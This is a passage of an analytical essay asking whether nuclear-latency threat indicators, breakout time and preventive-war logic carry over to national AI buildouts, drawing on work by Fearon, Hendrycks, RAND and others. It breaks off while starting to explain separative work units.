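# Do the warning signs of a nuclear weapons option apply to national AI buildouts?

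## What makes rivals fear a civilian nuclear programme?

A country has nuclear latency if it could make nuclear weapons but has not. It gains this ability by mastering uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, industrial processes that can produce both reactor fuel and the explosive material for a bomb's core. About thirty countries have had this ability at some time since the 1940s, and most of them never built a weapon. Other governments have treated these countries very differently from one another. Japan has kept its plants and its alliances, while Iran has faced sanctions, sabotage and two rounds of air strikes. Scholars explain the difference with threat indicators, which are observable features of a programme or its owner from which a rival infers danger.

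Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem. The United States, China and other countries are building data centres and training models that serve ordinary commerce but might also confer military power, and outsiders have to guess their purpose. Some of the nuclear indicators may help them guess, while others may mislead them.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. One way to produce it is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5%, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium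 to all of these levels.

The other route to a weapon uses plutonium. A working reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium. It can then go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon.

This is why scholars usually measure latency by whether a state has working enrichment or reprocessing plants. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel for decades without being latent in this sense. A related measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to. Building a usable weapon takes longer, because the state must also design and assemble the device.

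None of this is illegal in itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets members without nuclear weapons pursue peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their declarations through accounting and inspections, known as safeguards. Whether the treaty gives every member a right to enrich uranium is disputed. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, rejects the idea in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) and argues that its acceptance has made the latency problem much worse.

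Counts of latent countries vary. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) requires an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability and finds 32 states that have had one at some time, including the ten that also obtained the bomb, which leaves 22 that did not. A 2017 article by the same two political scientists gave nearly thirty latent states and nine armed ones. Another count, covering 1939 to 2013, has 31 latent states and 13 that deployed nuclear weapons at some point. The 13 presumably include countries such as Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Ford treats latency as a continuum on which almost any reasonably sophisticated country has a place. On that view, counting latent states makes little sense, and it is more useful to ask how close a country is to a weapon.

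Of the 32 states, only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme, and another 17 had one at some point without getting the bomb. Whitlark and Mehta also find, in a statistical analysis of all latent states, that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive countries towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. A government that justifies its plants by the need for electricity may be telling the truth, but given this history, a rival has little reason to take its word for it. The rival also has little reason to panic, since most of the unarmed states in the count had tried for a weapon and had still not got one by 2019.

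### Japan and Iran

Whitlark and Mehta judge Japan to be arguably the most advanced latent state, and its aspirations are purely civilian. Ford points out that it holds tons of separated plutonium and is developing longer-range strike systems. No government has bombed its nuclear plants. After 1972 the United States gave it substantial military and economic assistance, which Whitlark and Mehta credit to its openly civilian programme. This is hard to check, because Japan was already an American treaty ally and would probably have received help anyway.

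Iran's programme has had the opposite reception. In 2003 it became public that Iran had been concealing a weapons programme, and years of sanctions, cyberattacks and threats of force followed. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment but allowed it to continue, so Iran remained a latent nuclear state with the agreement of the other parties.

Ford gives two reasons for worrying about Iran and not about Germany, which belongs to the uranium enrichment consortium URENCO. When he spoke in December 2024, Iran was close to a weapon, and its government had destabilised the Middle East. Japan's plutonium also puts it fairly close to a weapon, but Ford thinks this latency may be useful because it might make Xi Jinping more cautious. The second reason must therefore matter more to him than the first. Chinese strategists would presumably see Japan's plutonium differently, so whether a programme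 is tolerated depends on who is judging it.

### Iran since June 2025

The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. It also kept Iran at least a year away from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared facilities, and was meant to do so for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. If enriched further, that could be enough for about ten weapons.

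On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void in November.

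The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor, and a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The second war seems to have changed little about Iran's nuclear position. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that American estimates of the time Iran would need to build a weapon had not changed since the summer of 2025. Aaj News' *US intelligence* gives that estimate as about nine months to a year.

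A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June halted the large-scale fighting, but both sides have traded strikes since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out IAEA access to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over, La Nouvelle Tribune reported in *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A week later President Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year without a deal, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026).

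The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating, but the material, the know-how and the hostility remained. Outsiders also lost their view of the programme. Before June 2025 inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% stock. Today the IAEA cannot establish where any of it is. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, but satellite pictures cannot show what is in a tunnel. The American government continued to worry after the plants were wrecked. Trump had declared the key enrichment facilities "completely and totally obliterated" in 2025, yet preventing an Iranian bomb was among his stated aims in February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes.

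### Five indicators

Scholars and officials draw on five kinds of indicator when they judge a latent programme.

- Technical thresholds are measurable points on the way to a weapon, such as a working enrichment plant or a stock of uranium at 60%. They give a rival an idea of what a country could do and how soon. They are much weaker evidence of what it wants.
- Secrecy covers undeclared plants, false declarations and the exclusion of inspectors. A rival may reason that a country interested only in fuel would have little to hide. But a country that expects sabotage or bombing has a reason to hide harmless plants too.
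- Rhetoric means what leaders say about the bomb, their enemies and their own intentions. Talk is cheap, so analysts give more weight to a costly signal, a statement or act that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive to imitate.
- Enmity is the record of hostility between the programme's owner and the country looking at it. It is a fact about the relationship, and the same centrifuges can alarm one neighbour and leave another indifferent.
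- Alliance ties may calm the ally who offers protection, because a protected country has less need of its own bomb and more to lose by building one. The protector also has ways of applying pressure. The ally's enemies need not find any of this comforting.

From Washington's point of view, Japan and Iran differ on almost all of these indicators. Japan's programme is open, its government disclaims nuclear weapons, and it is an ally. Iran has concealed work, threatened its neighbours and been an adversary for decades. Since both countries have ample technical capacity, the comparison is good evidence that capacity alone does not produce alarm. But because they differ in so many ways at once, it cannot show which of the other four indicators matter, or how much. Each of those needs evidence from other cases.

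### Does latency deter rivals or provoke them?

The theory of virtual deterrence predicts that rivals who fear a latent nuclear programme will act cautiously, which gives the country some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without having to build one. Latency provocation theory predicts that an unfinished capability invites sanctions and preventive action (sabotage, attack or coercion meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability) while the country still has no arsenal to deter them.

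In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that an armed attack on his country would lead it to make nuclear weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this warning and distinguishes three ways such a threat could deter an attacker. Kukoč threatened what Fuhrmann calls proliferation, in which the attacker later faces a nuclear-armed enemy. In the second, delayed attack, the victim finishes a bomb during the war and uses it. In the third, doubt, the attacker cannot be sure that the victim doesn't already have a bomb.

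Fuhrmann also sets out three requirements for any deterrent threat. The defender must be able to hurt the attacker or frustrate the attack, there must be some chance that the defender would act, and the attacker must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. The last requirement is difficult for a latent state, because being close to a bomb makes its threat to build one more believable but its promise not to build one less believable. Tristan Volpe, another scholar of latency, has argued that a moderate capability therefore gives the most bargaining power, because rivals can believe both the threat and the promise.

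The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that latent states were less likely than others to become targets in militarised disputes. Mehta and Whitlark found no such effect in their 2017 article, but they did find that latent states were more likely to start disputes and to come under American sanctions.

The two teams disagree partly because Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design and looked at violent disputes, so the teams were not measuring quite the same thing. There are also only about thirty latent states in all, so reclassifying a few could plausibly change a result. And if rivalry drives countries to seek latency, as Whitlark and Mehta find, then latent states will tend to be in dangerous regions, and some of the conflict around them would have happened even without latency.

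A more basic problem is that a yes-or-no variable for latency treats Spain and Iran alike. If latency protects some countries and endangers others, the average effect could be near zero, positive or negative, depending on the sample. Fuhrmann proposed in 2017 that latent deterrence works only if the potential attacker objects to the latent state getting the bomb, believes that an attack would not make a bomb less likely, and has less at stake than the defender.

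The second condition fits Iran well. In December 2024 Ford cited Iran as an example of latency working, arguing that its closeness to a weapon had led President Biden to oppose an Israeli strike on its nuclear facilities. Israel struck six months later, under a different American president, and the attackers evidently thought force would set the programme back. Supporters of virtual deterrence can fairly reply that Iran had run enrichment plants for nearly two decades before anyone openly bombed them. But Iran was closer to a bomb in June 2025 than under the 2015 deal, and it was attacked anyway. The record is mixed, and the middle position, that latency deters some rivals under some conditions, seems to fit it best. On that view, a rival's beliefs about the programme are central, and rivals base those beliefs on the indicators.

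### What a national AI buildout consists of

An AI buildout is a country's total public and private investment in chips, data centres, power, talent and advanced models. Specialised chips provide compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Data centres house thousands of these chips and use large amounts of electricity. Engineers use them for training runs, computations that usually last weeks or months and produce a model from data. They measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one at or near the best general capability of its time. Many developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

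A training run produces a large file of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Some developers publish theirs, and others can then run and modify these open-weight models. Copying a model leaves the original intact, whereas a country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it.

Private companies build and sell most of what goes into an AI buildout. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists private industry's dominance as a difference that researchers consistently raise between AI and nuclear technology, which states controlled early on. A rival therefore sees the plans of firms with customers and investors, and has to judge how far the government directs those firms or could take over what they have built.

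Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, theory or institutions for lessons about AI. They cover the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Scholars who make the comparison justify it by the scale of possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic stakes. They concede that AI is software, changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Most of the scholars who discuss an AI "arms race" reject the label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology.

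Hatz argues that an analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful without a close match, though critics think the two are too different to compare. People can use it to find concepts, keep radical proposals under consideration, and identify mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries could reject an AI plan that locks in one country's lead for the same reason. Hatz's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but the sample is skewed in its favour. It includes only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so most were written by people who already thought the comparison was worth making.

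The four areas also leave a gap, because few of their lessons concern how one country infers another's intentions from its programme. Much of the work borrows institutions or doctrines instead. Yet some of the proposals depend on such inferences. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, suggest that the threat of sabotage against AI infrastructure could deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI. The threat would work only if rivals could recognise an attempt in time and tell it apart from ordinary commercial growth. Hickey comes closest to addressing this problem, drawing on a Cold War missile treaty to call for better distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses.

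### Three tests for a borrowed indicator

An indicator that works for centrifuges must pass three tests to be useful for data centres. This set of tests is specific to this comparison and does not appear in the nuclear or AI literature.

The first is whether the indicator has a counterpart in AI that plays a similar role and that a foreign government could detect. A leader's speech carries over easily, but an inspector's measurement of a uranium sample may have no equivalent.

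The second test is diagnostic value, meaning how much more likely an indicator is under a hostile programme than under a harmless one. A power reactor has very little, because countries build them whether or not they want a bomb. A stock of uranium enriched to 60% has much more, because power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. A sign that appears equally often in both kinds of programme should not change a rival's estimate of whether the programme is hostile, however menacing the sign looks. An indicator can also lose diagnostic value, because a government that knows what its rivals look for can hide it or stage reassuring signs.

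The last test is whether rivals have reacted to the indicator with sanctions, export controls, sabotage or force. This is a separate test because governments can react to a worthless sign and overlook a good one. They made both errors over Iraq within about twelve years. Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War uncovered a nuclear weapons programme whose extent surprised foreign governments, and in 2003 the United States and its partners invaded over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Evidence that an indicator caused a reaction is rarely clear, because governments often have several motives and publish the most respectable one.

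## Is there an AI equivalent of the bomb?

Latency is the ability to reach a particular endpoint, and in the nuclear case everyone knows that endpoint is a bomb. A bomb needs a known amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and since Hiroshima the world has known what one does to a city. Israel and Iran agree on what a nuclear weapon is, even though they disagree about what Iran's centrifuges are for. An AI buildout has no agreed endpoint. People who worry about a rival's AI have at least four different outcomes in mind, which vary in how bad they would be, how suddenly they would arrive and how much evidence there is for them.

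### Four things a rival might fear

The most extreme candidate is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it could come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see such a system more as a way to speed up all military research at once than as a weapon. They distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its holder's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked.

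*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first developer of superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military power grew extremely fast or in a single jump, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

Losing the ability to retaliate would be frightening even if no rival went on to dominate the world. A nuclear power is fairly safe from conquest as long as it can absorb an attack and still strike back, which strategists call a secure second strike. AI might threaten this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, describes a hypothetical case in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten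 times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. That submarine would start its service facing detection science fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time it retired. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and nobody has shown that AI is about to make submarines easy to find.

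The evidence for offensive cyber capability is stronger. JPMorganChase reports that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, can find software vulnerabilities that the best human experts and earlier AI systems missed. The bank's analysts think such models could suddenly widen the gap between the United States and China and expose civilian systems such as energy and health to attack by states. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so it is hard to say which country gains.

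The least dramatic outcome is gradual military and economic gain. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often mattered more to the balance of power than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was a tool for commercial navigation that also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. AI is spreading fast. By early 2026 the United States had more than five million AI chips, by the paper's rough estimate, and about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models. Yet Pruet and colleagues judged that this output was not yet changing the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. OpenAI has an incentive to promote its products, which makes this judgment more believable.

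The most frightening outcomes, which are also the ones that could justify an attack, have the least evidence behind them. A country that expects its rival to gain gradually has good reason to compete but little reason to start a war. The case for war depends heavily on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that it could not. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

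He starts by explaining that nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. A country with only conventional forces generally has to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its own.

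To undo this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops practically all of them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. If a strike needed a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole strike would succeed only about 37% of the time. Real plans have backups, so this is only an illustration. Fearon makes the stronger argument that without realistic tests, even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success, and the defender could make the problem harder with decoys. A cyberattack on the enemy's command network might avoid some of these steps, but the damage would be temporary,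 and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder. An enemy can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver a weapon without missiles. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a small nuclear device could be smuggled in the same way. Ukraine recently smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against Russian airfields.

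Even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would therefore not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the stakes.

He accepts that AGI could matter in other ways, such as by helping a country seize marginal territory or helping China disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons than about states doing so. His reassurance applies only to countries with well-protected nuclear forces. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a reliable nuclear ally could still reasonably fear subnuclear dominance.

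The argument is persuasive against the idea that AGI would give its owner the confidence to launch a first strike, but less persuasive about timing. If undersea sensing improved as quickly as in OpenAI's illustration, a navy might need years to find new ways of hiding its warheads, and Fearon himself says that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. The attacker would also need time to build and install the sensors. Even so, a country could be unsure of its deterrent for a time, which would be dangerous in a crisis.

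### Attacks based on false beliefs

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI would actually do or when it will arrive. If Chinese leaders believed that an American laboratory was about to make their deterrent useless, they might attack the laboratory even if Fearon was right and the deterrent was safe. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a loose precedent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

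AGI's advocates have made many claims that could encourage such beliefs. Mueller lists their claims that AGI could give a country offensive power that others cannot resist, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. A government that believed even half of these claims about an enemy's programme would find it hard not to act.

Leaders may also hold beliefs that make an attack less likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Bombing American laboratories would then be self-defeating, and spying on them would make much more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

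Mueller notes that AI facilities could become targets in wars that are not about AGI, so an attack on a data centre does not always reveal a fear of it. For example, Iran hit Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Rivals cannot easily see how far a country has got, because the important progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, which satellites cannot count the way they count missiles. Governments that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. Each arms in response to the other, and striking early may come to look safer than waiting. Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer if governments could follow it through published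 evaluations, model disclosures and the size of computing facilities. AGI might then help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would interpret a threat.

Kreps makes a stronger case for visibility than for speed. Miles Brundage, whose chapter follows hers, sees speed itself as a danger because it tempts companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's historical example also weakens her argument. She points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Americans had the bomb throughout that period and the Soviets had it from 1949. The uncertainty was largely about what each side would do with it, and AGI's arrival would not settle that question either.

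### How a shift in power can make war rational

Fearon also wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard account of why governments sometimes choose war even though both sides know it will harm them. One of his explanations covers preventive war, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

A declining state and a rising state dispute something worth 100 points, such as lasting influence over a region. Each would lose 10 points by going to war. If they fight today, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning everything, so war is worth 50 to it (60 minus 10). War is worth 30 to the rising state (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the declining state between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both, and they should be able to find one.

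Now suppose AGI will soon cut the declining state's chance of winning to 20%. War will then be worth 70 to the rising state, which will refuse any deal that gives it less. The declining state can therefore expect to keep at most 30 if it waits. Fighting now is worth 50 to it, so it attacks.

Both states would do better than they would in a war if the rising state left its rival 60 points in the future. The rival would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 40 instead of 30. The rising state could promise this, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The rising state could get around it by handing over something worth at least 20 today that it could not take back later.

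In this model, the declining state attacks when the shift in power is worth more than the total cost of war to both sides. In the example, the shift is worth 40 points and the total cost is 20. If nuclear weapons raised the cost of war to 40 for each side, the total would be 80 and the same shift would no longer justify an attack. Much therefore depends on Fearon's argument about deterrence. If nuclear retaliation remains possible, a country can become much weaker relative to a rival and still have no good reason to fight.

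Now suppose that the declining state is unsure whether AGI will cause the shift, but expects the best available deal either way. Waiting is worth 70 without the shift and 30 with it. If the state thinks the shift has an even chance of happening, waiting is worth 50, the same as fighting. If it puts the chance at 80%, waiting is worth only 38 and it attacks. This illustrates Mueller's point, because the state would attack whether the 80% estimate came from good intelligence or from a salesman.

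The example also assumes that an attack would stop the shift, which Iran's experience since 2025 gives reason to doubt. An attack that delayed AGI by a year would be worth much less than one that prevented it, and might make the victim more determined to build it.

### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine AGI development using a framework of variables that shape preventive war. They assume rapid technical progress continues and ask how it would affect politics. After considering three scenarios, they judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but somewhat more likely when a country is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

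In this analysis, the risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the later version of the paper, said the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". People who advise governments therefore face an awkward choice if they think AGI will transform the balance of power, because persuading leaders of this may raise the odds of an attack.

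The bargaining example helps explain why a low estimate is reasonable. Leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was large and probable, that a war would harm them less than the shift would, and that an attack would work. Serious doubt about any one of these could hold them back.

Nuclear history fits the finding about monopolies. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Russell made his proposal while only the United States had the bomb. In both cases an established nuclear power would have attacked a newcomer, as Israel and the United States later did in Iran. An established nuclear power knows what the weapon can do and has its own arsenal to fall back on if the attack goes badly.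 A country behind in AI would instead have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast.

Some Americans have nevertheless proposed considering an attack to prevent a monopoly, the kind that Burdette and Demelash think relatively less likely. Jacob Stokes, an analyst in Washington, wrote in 2026 that if China seemed close to reaching AGI first, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, including before the system was finished. His proposal is not government policy.

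Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to be a normal part of the rivalry. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this, no country would dare to try. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to act even if they expected the country to lose control of its system, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and could end with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI superpowers are already in this position, and to keep it stable they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate, place AI facilities far from cities and make data centres more transparent.

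This does not flatly contradict Burdette and Demelash, because they estimate the chance of war and much sabotage would fall short of war. Also, if the threat of sabotage worked, there would be little sabotage to observe.

But the threat may not be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. These are strong objections to air strikes but weaker ones to quiet sabotage. Mueller observes that an attack that costs very little may be worth trying even if its chance of success is tiny, but that an attack small enough to deny is also likely to do less damage. Spying and minor sabotage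 therefore seem much more likely than a campaign that could stop a determined superpower.

Katzke and Futerman are more worried about war, but their argument depends on two assumptions borrowed from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: the first developer will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, China and Russia have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this danger only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or thought they could still win the race. Anyone who accepts Fearon's view of deterrence will reject the first assumption, and can then reject both this reason to expect war and the case for racing.

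Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. An agreement that both sides could verify would therefore solve a trust dilemma. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND and Perry World House volume, are much more pessimistic about verification for AI in general, where civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

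Formal models do not settle the question, because their results depend on the modeller's assumptions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models several versions of the race as a game, and cooperation becomes possible when he adds wider dangers such as misuse or proliferation. An essay from the Lowy Institute instead predicts a reckless race, because if the winner's lead would be permanent, each government has a reason to rush out an unsafe system before the other deploys one.

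RAND has also built a game, Breakwater, in which players act out the American and Chinese competition for AGI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game's purpose as finding out when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or force, and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. RAND sensibly treats the early plays as a source of initial observations and hypotheses. In another AI strategy game, players used cyberwarfare widely, especially for espionage. Games like these can reveal moves that analysts have missed, but they are a poor guide to how likely those moves are, because the players don't face the consequences of a real conflict.

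In all these accounts, much of the danger comes from the expectation that AGI will bring a huge and lasting lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the bargaining example, better defences would reduce the shift in power that a rival's AGI could cause, and attacking a more resilient industry would be less useful.

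### Measuring distance from an undefined endpoint

American and Chinese leaders may not have the same endpoint in mind. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, describes AI as a foundational technology in which no major power wants to fall behind and as a source of risks that cross borders. The two governments share at least one specific fear. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as RAND's *Potential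 for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes.

American experts disagree among themselves just as much. Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House volume worked without a common definition of AGI. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller's definition includes autonomous self-improvement, and he does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Kreps thinks it is 15 to 30 years away, while Fearon uses the term so broadly that it covers models already in use. Depending on who is right, a large American data centre in 2026 is past the endpoint, about a year from it or decades short of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

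Breakout time has no equivalent in AI because there is no agreed endpoint. The 2015 nuclear deal could set a minimum breakout time for Iran because the parties knew how much uranium a bomb needs and how fast a given number of centrifuges could enrich it. An analyst can estimate how much compute a country has, but cannot tell from that how much more it needs, or whether compute is what it lacks.

Other indicators are also less useful for AI. A hidden enrichment plant is alarming partly because it could supply the last ingredient for a weapon, but a hidden training run could be either the last step to superintelligence or one of hundreds of unimportant experiments. A promise not to build AGI doesn't reassure a rival that defines AGI differently. The pre-AGI zone that worries Kreps may have no recognisable end. Enmity and alliance ties are less affected because they don't measure technical progress.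 A government that can't tell how close a rival is to AGI will probably rely more on what it already thinks of that rival.

Deterrence also becomes harder. As Fuhrmann argued about nuclear latency, a threat works only if the target believes that holding back will spare it from punishment. Under MAIM, holding back means not bidding for dominance, which a country can do only if it knows what counts as a bid. If the line is unclear, a cautious government might stop well short of it, but a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to hurry.

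Rivals could reduce the problem by watching for particular capabilities instead of AGI. Finding submerged submarines and breaking into a power grid's control systems are abilities that analysts can define in advance, and developers can at least partly test their own models for the second. A government could then try to judge how close a rival was to a specific capability. It would still be exposed to any weapon that nobody had thought to list, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to produce some of those.

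## Can computing power be read like uranium enrichment?

Compute is the part of an AI buildout that people most often compare to enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips are now strategically important in the way uranium was in the nuclear era, and Hatz finds several proposals that adapt controls on fissile material to the supply of chips. The comparison is attractive because enrichment is one of nuclear analysts' best technical warning signs. From the enrichment percentage alone, they can calculate how much of the work of making bomb material a country has already done. Whether anyone can do the same with FLOP depends on why that percentage is so informative.

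### The work behind a bomb's uranium

A centrifuge splits uranium gas into two streams, one with a slightly higher concentration of uranium-235 and one with a slightly lower concentration. Because each machine makes so little difference, operators link hundreds or thousands of them, passing the richer stream forward and the poorer one back. The plant produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted uranium, known as tails.

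Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number depends on the mass of the product and on three concentrations of uranium-235: in the feed that goes in, in the product and in the tails. It does not depend on how good the centrifuges are. To calculate it, engineers first give each concentration x a value:

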